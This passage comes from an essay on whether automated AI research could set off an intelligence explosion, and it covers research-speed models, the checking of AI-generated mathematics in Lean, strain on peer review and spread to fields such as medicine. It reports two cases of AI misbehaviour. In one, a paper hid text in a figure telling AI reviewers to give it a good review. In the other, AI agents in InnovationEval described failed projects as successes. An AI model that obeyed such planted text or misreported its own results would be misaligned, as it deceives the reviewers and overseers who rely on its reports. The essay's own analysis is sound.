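Naam's September essay also argued that there was no sign of acceleration. That argument is weaker now, because METR has since reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a version that is consistent with METR's result. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. A company can keep accelerating for a while by spending more, but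 the loop in premise 4 has to continue without extra spending.

### Can a million researchers work on one problem?

The simple model assumes that doubling the number of researchers at a company always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many it already has. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers using today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and some of those steps must wait for others.

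Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time, which better tools can raise. For instance, an accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. Software that coordinates teams of agents does something similar in AI research. The effective amount of research is set by the number of researchers or the number that current tools can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller.

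After full automation, if the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, it never limits progress, and the simple model is correct. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress still explodes but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up research but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

Even a small lag would matter if *r* were only slightly above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, if the ceiling rises by 0.9% for every 1% improvement in software, each doubling takes about 97% of the time of the last, instead of 93% with no lag. If the ceiling rises by less than about 0.83%, the doublings get longer and the explosion never happens. At an *r* of 3, progress would still accelerate if the ceiling rose by as little as 0.34%.

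In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with large groups of today's agents and finds that they mainly solve problems faster, while their ability to solve harder problems often improves less and less as the group grows. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from Interconnects, also predicts more friction and repetition as companies add agents and compute. Anthropic's nine weak-to-strong agents showed similar repetition, soon converging on similar approaches when nobody gave them different directions.

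Trammell mentions several ways around the ceiling. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so switching from people to machines could raise the ceiling a lot at once. Companies might also be able to make AI researchers think more differently from one another than people do, although today's models are much too alike. As an example of why such differences matter, Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

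Making each researcher better, instead of adding more of them, is the most important way around the coordination problem. Even a team that coordinates badly benefits if all its members get better at choosing experiments. The compute multipliers in *TasteVal* suggest that AI systems have recently been improving quickly at this skill. Trammell's argument therefore weakens forecasts that treat progress as the result of a growing population of identical researchers much more than it weakens those that expect AI systems to become more insightful.

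Mathematics provides some evidence on each side. Many people attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the flow of fluids, to a large group of agents working together, which suggests that groups can sometimes solve very hard problems. But agents can check each step of a proof quickly, whereas they have to wait for a training run to find out whether a training method works at full scale.

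### The time each round takes

Delays also limit how explosive the loop can be. The simple model treats improvement as continuous, so better software helps with research as soon as it exists. In practice, a company has to train a new system before using it. Ord (2026) calls the time each trip round the loop takes the "generation time" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

Suppose that every generation takes three months, and that the first doubles the ability of AI systems, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After a year, their ability is more than 32,000 times greater. This growth is far faster than exponential, but ability is still finite on any given date. If instead each generation only doubles ability but takes half as long as the one before (three months, then six weeks, then three weeks), an unlimited number of generations would fit into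 six months, and ability would grow without limit in that time.

Ord shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. This is easy to miss in the usual formula, where growth switches from exponential to infinite as the exponent on *A* passes 1. Other formulas produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. That makes a true mathematical singularity less likely, but it is not very reassuring, since a 32,000-fold improvement in a year would still be explosive.

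Generation time matters more for judging specific forecasts. In Forethought's model with an *r* of 3, the first doubling takes one month, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Large training runs can currently take three months or more, so progress could be that fast only if most improvements came from changing existing systems, or if training runs became far shorter.

Forethought argues that training runs could become shorter because better methods make training more efficient. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a system with 10 times as much effective compute. Each round would produce a less capable system than it could have, because the company used some of the gain to save time. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion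 rather than prevent it. It reaches a similar conclusion about training data in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

### What the forecasts assume

Forecasters disagree about both when the loop could start and what it would do. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

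The forecast's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast depends heavily on whether that speed-up continues. The predicted dates should be later if the speed-up came partly from a backlog of easy jobs or some other one-time change. If it came instead from AI systems getting steadily better at research, it is the kind of early sign we would expect before an explosion.

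The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The most cautious author at the AI Futures Project gives 35% for a similar outcome a year earlier, so the two differ less than their headline dates suggest. Most of the remaining disagreement seems to be about how long the last human tasks will take to automate. Until AI systems can do those tasks, *R* is not proportional to *A*, and even a high *r* would not start an explosion.

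Patel's view is closer to the AI Futures Project's, but for a different reason. According to Noahpinion's essay, Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. In both fields, models can combine ideas from neighbouring areas, check the results and practise thousands of times. Patel adds that today's AI systems already work at about 10 times human speed. Working nights and weekends, each automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

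The comparison with mathematics is more convincing for research problems where results can be scored clearly and quickly than for open-ended ones. The figure of 50 also measures work rather than results, and even a very fast researcher has to wait for experiments to finish.

Chan and colleagues base their timeline on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. If the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to carry out research projects lasting several months. That would automate much of the work, but not necessarily the choice of which projects to pursue.

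### Measuring the loop before it closes

Companies could collect much better evidence than anyone has now. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. This would show how large a group can get before its members start duplicating each other's work, and whether better coordination software changes that size. Because every group would start from the same place, the experiment would separate λ from β, which is hard to do with historical data.

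Other numbers are available only inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI researchers. Together with figures on the pace of progress, these reports would allow much better estimates of *r*. They also want governments to prepare ways to slow automated research, such as limits on how much AI systems may improve within a given period, and to plan for emergencies.

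Slowing AI progress probably wouldn't help, according to Noahpinion's essay. If an explosion starts once AI passes some threshold, then halving the pace of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and only a complete halt, which the essay calls impossible, would prevent it. But if Chan and colleagues' calculation is roughly right, progress could go from today's pace to ten times that pace in about a year and a half. Even a two-year delay would give governments more extra time beforehand than they would have to react once the explosion had begun.

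## What happens when results arrive faster than people can check them?

A self-sustaining loop would produce research results far faster than people could check them. In mathematics, something like this had already begun by autumn 2026. AI systems could return a finished proof for a difficult problem within hours, and mathematicians then had to work out which proofs to trust.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

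On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) quotes an instruction from that prompt to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. By one ranking, the results covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

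If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. At that rate, one copy of the model could have produced all 372 results in under seven weeks, not counting time spent on failures.

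Reading the AI-generated manuscripts takes much longer than producing them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of those in number theory, and only seven seemed notable to him. Only one had a computer-checked proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found even the 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

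About 42% of the main results came with proofs that a computer could check, leaving roughly 216 for people to check. If each took a specialist two weeks, one person would need more than eight years to check them all. Mathematics has many specialists, but often only a few know a given problem well enough to check a result, and they have their own work to do.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in its own audit, while Infobae says outside experts found them.

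Errors that spread like this are especially dangerous when research moves quickly. Suppose 2% of unchecked papers contain a serious mistake. A result that depends on 20 of these papers has a 33% chance of resting on at least one mistake, compared with 2% for a result that depends on only one. Automated researchers that build on each other's work every few hours could produce a chain of 20 papers before anyone had read the first.

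Zvi argues that the proofs must be fairly reliable, because many mathematicians would love to find mistakes and few mistakes have turned up. This argument is convincing for the famous problems, but less so for obscure ones, where perhaps nobody has looked for mistakes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of those that no computer has checked will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

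### What a proof checker settles

The computer-checked proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft Research in 2013. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains that a mathematical statement can work like the specification for a program, and a proof like a program that meets it. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2*m* and 2*n*. The proof that their sum is even is in effect a small program that takes *m* and *n* and returns the whole number *m* + *n*, which is half the sum. Lean checks that this works for every *m* and *n*, which can't be shown by testing examples.

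Lean checks a proof in two stages. A large, complicated part of the software translates what a person or an AI system writes into very simple logical steps. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks each step. Mistakes in the first part do little harm, because the kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step. The kernel could also have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

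Checking of this kind used to take years. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only 99% sure the proof was right. In 2003, Hales started a project to check it by computer, which took until 2014. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that in 2026, OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 hours translating the solution into Lean and verifying it.

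However, Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the statement somebody wrote in Lean. A person still has to check that this is the statement they meant. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, which is true only because there are no even primes above 2. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the danger as "a theorem that is true and off target". The statements are much shorter than the proofs, though. For a release of ten results in August, a reader had to check twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

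In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who trusted the paper because Lean had verified the result would therefore have been studying an argument Lean had never checked.

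The other dispute is about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. OpenAI said it had proved that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense, and that this was part of a famous prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit argues that the official problem description specifically excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved, unless it comes with further properties. Running the checker again would not resolve this dispute, because the disagreement is about whether the theorem counts as part of the prize problem.

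Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether a result is new, whether it matters, or who deserves credit. After OpenAI's results in August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported complaints that the company was not meeting the academic standards required of mathematicians.

### How people dealt with a proof too long to read

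The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how a proof can be checked when nobody can read it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found the proof with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper.

The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had full confidence in the proof. Buzzard had recently proposed four questions to ask about any proof that someone says Lean has verified, and Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* goes through the answers for this one:

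- **Is the statement the right one?** Alpöge used a one-line definition that was already in Lean's shared library and that he had not written.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file. An isolated reconstruction at MIT was identical down to the last byte.
- **Does it prove exactly that statement?** A separate comparison tool confirmed that it does.
- **Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Every version of the kernel accepted the proof, and one of them took only 28 minutes.

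According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, other people later shortened the proof to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000. Reading one line a second without sleeping would take 197 days for the original and about 21 hours for the shortest version. Leading mathematicians have begun to understand the argument, though shorter code is not always clearer. Alpöge expects it to become much simpler still, and says the method also proves a more general form of the hypothesis.

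In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that mathematicians have since tidied up and extended the result.

Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a roughly 940-page draft of a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. He shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, but it has gaps and people are still working through it. Although the proof Alpöge announced is far longer, it took a day to confirm because it was complete and a machine could read it.

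Understanding will take longer than checking. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said that the question in mathematics is why something is true, and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". The lack of an explanation is a serious loss for mathematicians, but it need not slow automated research, because an AI system can use the Riemann hypothesis in its next Lean proof whether or not anybody understands why it is true. Lack of understanding slows the research only if the next good ideas have to come from people.

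### Experiments are harder to check than proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Zvi quotes his remarks in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

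AI research relies on experiments whose results vary by chance, so an idea that passes a test does not definitely work. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 10 work. If 90% of the good ideas pass, and 5% of the bad ones pass by luck, then 9 good ideas and about 50 bad ones will pass. Only about 15% of the apparent successes are real.

Repeating the test on those 59 ideas would leave about 8 good ones and only 2 or 3 bad ones. But if the second test has to use a larger model and uses 100 times as much compute per idea, checking the 59 takes nearly six times as much compute as testing all 1,000 did. Lean avoids this problem because its kernel rejects any proof that doesn't work, even if the AI system fails at nine tenths of the problems it tries.

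Repeating an experiment at the same scale also cannot show whether the gain will hold at a larger scale. One method from Anthropic's nine agents, for example, brought no clear improvement at full scale. Researchers cannot safely rely on agents' own reports either, since both models in InnovationEval described failed projects as successes. A mathematician can run a proof checker on an AI system's proof without relying on the system's account of it, but a researcher who receives a promising experimental result has to find out how many times the agent ran the experiment and which runs it left out.

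One of the October results falls between the two fields. OpenAI's model proved that computers can multiply large matrices (grids of numbers) in a number of steps that grows roughly as *n*^2.25, where *n* is the number of rows. The previous record was about *n*^2.37. At 10,000 rows, the difference in the exponent alone would mean about a third as many steps. But these formulas leave out a constant factor, which can be enormous, and nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Training AI models consists largely of multiplying matrices, so a method that was faster in practice could make training cheaper. Showing that it had done so would take an efficient program running on real chips, because a proof about the exponent isn't enough.

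OpenAI's account of how it got the results is also an experimental claim. The company says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat this as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. Whether the model solved a problem alone in three hours or needed help doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal for forecasting AI progress, and it can't be determined by checking the proof in Lean.

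### Peer review under strain

Fields without a proof checker depend mainly on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. The supply of reviewers grows with the number of researchers, but AI lets each researcher write more papers without increasing their time for reviewing to match. If each of the 60,000 submissions to the ICLR conference received three reviews, at four hours per review, the reviewing would take 720,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work.

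Some reviewers use AI too, and some authors have tried to exploit this. Retraction Watch describes a paper with text hidden in one of its figures, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The text was an instruction to any AI system reading the paper to give it a "balanced but ultimately good review". A journal published the paper, and the publisher later retracted it.

An audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found that about one paper in 277 cited a source that does not exist in the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Such papers are still rare, and a false reference does not mean that the findings are wrong. But looking up a reference is one of the easiest checks a reviewer can make. If reviewers and editors increasingly miss false references, they are probably missing subtler faults as well.

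### The pull towards work that is easy to score

Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that AI has advanced especially fast in mathematics partly because answers are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. The worry is that research will drift towards whatever is easy to score. Woit argues in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians earn credit for solving open problems, though this is only a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI collected as much of that credit as it could. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in an October lecture that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms the long-term health of mathematics.

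The same could happen in AI research. Suppose a company divides its effort equally between making training cheaper, which is easy to score, and finding out whether its models have learned hidden goals, which is not. If agents make the first kind of work ten times as productive and the second only one and a half times, the company will learn to build stronger models nearly seven times as fast as it learns whether they are safe. A manager comparing results per dollar might then move money from the second to the first, widening the gap. The company could instead use the time it saves on training to study safety, but that would mean choosing to act against its short-term interests.

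Researchers already have little time to check the work of AI agents. In October, OpenAI's agents did about 40 workdays' worth of work per researcher each week. A researcher who spent a 40-hour week only checking that work would have about an hour for each of those workdays.

In a related argument, Defector's essay says that mathematicians used to come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, which slowly renewed the stock of good problems. If AI systems solve the old ones in hours, people will struggle less and may find fewer new ones. A field with a large backlog could then use it up within a few years.

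That would not happen if AI systems learned to pose good problems themselves. Some of the questions in OpenAI's release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them, rather than anyone at the company. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked.

### Can AI do the checking?

The obvious way to keep up with AI results is to have AI check them. In mathematics, this already works on a large scale. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company used a fleet of agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. This filled a big gap in the mathematics available in Lean, so future proofs in the same area can build on it. The many connections between the theorems also help expose badly translated definitions,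 because a wrong definition will often make a later proof fail.

Journals have begun to accept work of this kind. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's system writes a proof in Lean, a separate program checks it, and mathematicians add an explanation. Referees can then concentrate on whether the result is new and interesting.

Software can benefit too, if somebody can state exactly what a program should do. In a March talk, de Moura (2026, *Lean*) described how a general-purpose AI system had rewritten zlib, a widely used file-compression program, and proved the new version correct for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thinks to try. The same approach could catch many bugs in AI companies' experiment code. But nobody knows how to write a specification for a good training method, because the purpose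 of the experiment is to find out whether the method is good.

Where no formal check exists, AI systems have to judge the work as a human reviewer would, and the evidence that they can do this well is weaker. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested whether models could find mistakes in difficult proofs written in ordinary language. One of the best checking models at the time scored 78.3 on an older test of the same skill but only 37.3 on these harder proofs. Models have improved a lot since then, but the AI reviewer in the 2026 shadow evaluations still did not get the agents to fix their most serious faults.

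AI systems can also make their work easier to check. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reported that strong models were trained to write solutions that weaker models could verify, and that people also found these solutions easier to evaluate. Many of the October manuscripts were evidently hard to read, so a company can have a method like this and still publish papers that experts struggle to follow.

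An AI company could have a second agent repeat every promising experiment from scratch, without seeing the first agent's report. This would catch many lucky runs and false claims, and would take little extra compute if only a small share of ideas looked promising. But both agents would use the same benchmark, so somebody would still have to check that it measures the right thing, just as somebody has to check that a statement in Lean expresses the intended claim.

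## Would faster AI research make technology in general advance very fast?

Premise 5 is that progress spreads from AI to technology in general. It probably would, but at very different speeds in different fields. Fields in which people mostly think and calculate could speed up enormously. Fields that depend on animals, patients or heavy equipment would speed up much less, at least until AI systems could build and run the equipment.

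### A century of progress in a decade

The best-known forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. He guesses that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

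The guess rests on Amodei's view that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and many come years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that hundreds of similar discoveries are already possible but no one has made the connection, and that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast.

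Like other claims about a backlog of ideas, this one relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks obvious now because it worked, and nobody knows how many equally plausible connections would have led nowhere.

Amodei doubts that progress could become a hundred times faster, because experiments take time and many depend on the results of earlier ones. For the same reason, Amodei's forecast does not rely much on AI systems improving themselves. In a footnote quoted in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects self-improvement to happen but to matter less than people imagine, since factors other than intelligence will limit science outside AI.

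Forethought reaches a similar forecast with a growth model that accounts for duplicated work and for discoveries getting harder to make. In this model, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. In Forethought's conservative scenario, once AI systems contribute as much research effort as all humans combined, total effort grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade, which would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

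This version of the model treats research as pure thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, Forethought assumes that a century of technological progress in a decade would take a 10,000-fold increase in research effort, which still leaves a large margin. But the size of this allowance is a guess, and it assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If a question needs a ten-year study of patients, extra thinking may not answer it any sooner.

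Forethought replies that abundant thinking would make each experiment far more useful. Researchers could put the equivalent of millions of years of work into designing the best experiments, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. People who used to do the thinking could run experiments instead, until robots took over that work.

### Factories that build factories

Another way to overcome a shortage of equipment is to make much more of it. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes an "industrial explosion" in three phases. First, AI systems direct human workers, which would not require better robots. Then robots and factories build more robots and factories, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom.

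In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast the second phase could go. The estimate starts from US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder adds how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then calculates the fastest the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. In a simplified economy where 100 machines make 110 new ones a year and 10 wear out, the number of machines doubles in a year.

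The real tables give a similar result. If all physical work were automated, output would double about every year instead of every few decades, according to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Binder later allowed for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes in production, and put the fastest doubling time at four to eight months.

These are estimates of what is possible. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought the analysis showed very little about how likely such an explosion was. The analysis also describes making more goods rather than inventing new ones. It matters for premise 5 mainly because an economy like this could supply laboratories with far more equipment.

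### The tasks that AI cannot do

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, worked out how much the tasks AI cannot do would hold research back. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI systems. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress possible.

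The parameter θ measures the same property as the elasticity of substitution, but on a different scale. The lower θ is, the more the slow tasks hold back the fast ones. In an earlier study of hundreds of fields, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones found a typical θ of about −1, equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5.

The average American laboratory spends roughly a third of its budget on machines and two thirds on people. If its machines became infinitely good at their tasks, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5 times, because two thirds of the work would remain. But the laboratory would also no longer need to spend money on the machine tasks, so it could move that money to the remaining work and do 1.5 times as much of it. The total speed-up would be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times.

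At a θ of −1, the general rule is

maximum speed-up = 1 / (share of spending on tasks that AI cannot do)²

| Share of spending on tasks that AI cannot do | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 67% | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 32% | 10 times |
| 10% | 100 times |

So the number of kinds of task AI can take over matters more than how well it does them. Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times faster, a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In the example, AI would have to do more than half of the work that people do now to reach that speed. If AI took over 90% of that work and also became infinitely good at every machine task, research could become 225 times faster. But if half of the machine budget pays for equipment that AI cannot improve, research would become only about 18 times faster under the same rule.

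Jones finds some support for this in economics. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much.

The exact numbers are less certain. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ from differences among the people in research teams, and machines may combine differently. If θ were −0.5, the exponent in the rule would be 3 instead of 2, and a tenfold speed-up would be possible with 46% of spending still on tasks that AI cannot do. The set of such tasks will also change, especially if robots improve.

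A second limit is that the economy combines the products of many fields. Suppose a family spends half its money on computing and half on housing, and always wants them in the same proportion. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper and the price of housing does not change, the family can afford only about twice as much of each.

Forethought argues that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest, so a century of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine made none. This seems right at the start of an acceleration, when the fast-moving fields still account for much of what people buy. Later, as the fast-moving fields' products get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on them, and the slow fields matter more to overall progress.

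### Cheap thinking and scarce machines

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to the economy as a whole. They divide production into a physical part, which changes things in the world, and an intelligence part, which makes those changes more useful. A restaurant, for example, needs a cook as well as a recipe, and a better recipe can only improve the meal so much. Their formula has the same form as the earlier one for labour and compute:

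output = (τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *P* is physical production, *I* is intelligence, and τ is the weight on the physical part. They set ρ at about −0.67, which means that each part needs the other. With equal weights, ten times as much intelligence roughly doubles output. Another tenfold increase adds only about 25%, and even unlimited intelligence could not raise output above 2.8 times its original level.

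Physical capital such as buildings and machinery has been growing slowly, by about 3% a year in the United States, or 16% in five years. By contrast, Kording and Marinescu estimate that AI for a given task costs half what it did six months earlier. If that continued for five years, AI would become about 1,000 times cheaper. The average price of an industrial robot has fallen much less, from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline has slowed considerably.

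This is a good explanation of why very cheap AI might raise output only modestly, but the model leaves out most of what premise 5 is about. In the model, intelligence makes better use of physical production but never invents a better machine or a cheaper way to build one. The value of ρ is also based on how American manufacturers substitute machines for workers, because nobody has measured how readily thinking and physical work substitute for each other.

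Kording and Marinescu's forecast differs from Binder's mainly because they expect physical capital to keep growing slowly. If robots could build factories without people, physical capital could double every year and output would not level off. Until robots can do that, Kording and Marinescu's forecast that output will level off is more realistic.

### From mathematics to medicine

Mathematics requires hardly any physical work that could slow it down, and AI has already transformed the field. As soon as OpenAI released its computer-checked proofs in October 2026, other mathematicians or AI systems could build on them.

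The same abilities can spread slowly in medicine. Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, identified a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, reports that Robin did in hours the reading and analysis that would typically take a team weeks or months. But finding a candidate is only the start of drug development. Even the first experiments depended on what the laboratory could get. According to a reader's comment on the essay, Robin proposed using primary retinal cells, but the team used a standard cell line because it was available sooner.

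Other fields fall between these two:

| Field | Physical work that research has to wait for |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Almost none |
| AI software | Experiments on computer chips |
| Chip design and robotics | Making and testing prototypes |
| Drug development | Cell cultures, animal studies and trials in people |
| Particle physics | Building and running accelerators |

Blekhman thinks AI speeds up almost none of the steps that set the pace of biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and some applications are never funded. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. Researchers also wait for ethics committees, data agreements between universities, visas and peer review. If reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project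 by less than 5%.

The 5% figure is illustrative and leaves out the benefit of choosing better experiments. If a team needs ten successive one-year experiments to find something that works, and better planning reduces that to five, the project takes half as long, even though each experiment still takes a year. This is why Amodei describes AI as a virtual biologist that directs the whole research process, rather than a tool for analysing data.

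Amodei similarly argues that many clinical trials are slow because they have to measure the small benefits of drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works five times as well can be tested on about a twenty-fifth as many patients. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, were approved in nine months. Larger effects help less when the disease develops slowly. Researchers testing a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease may have to wait years to see who gets ill.

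A San Francisco start-up called Capable has tried to remove the delays. According to Blekhman, its laboratory goes from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six parts designs drugs with AI. An in-house animal facility, experiments approved in advance, and vets on standby saved much of the time. Blekhman takes this as evidence that institutions matter more than AI. The example also suggests that a company with enough money can remove many of the delays, and better AI designs would give it a stronger reason to do so.

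Replying to Amodei in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen expected slower progress because he thought legal and institutional limits would be more restrictive than Amodei did.

How much of medical research counts as physical depends on how its tasks are classified. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* lists 14 tasks of medical scientists and classifies only 6 as needing nothing beyond abstract reasoning. If AI could do none of the other 8 and every task cost the same, Jones's rule would limit the speed-up to a factor of about 3. But AI agents might learn to do several of the 8, such as planning studies, from a computer. If only the 3 most clearly hands-on tasks remained (handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating instruments), the limit would be a factor of about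 22. Amodei's tenfold forecast lies between these limits.

### Does skill at AI research carry over?

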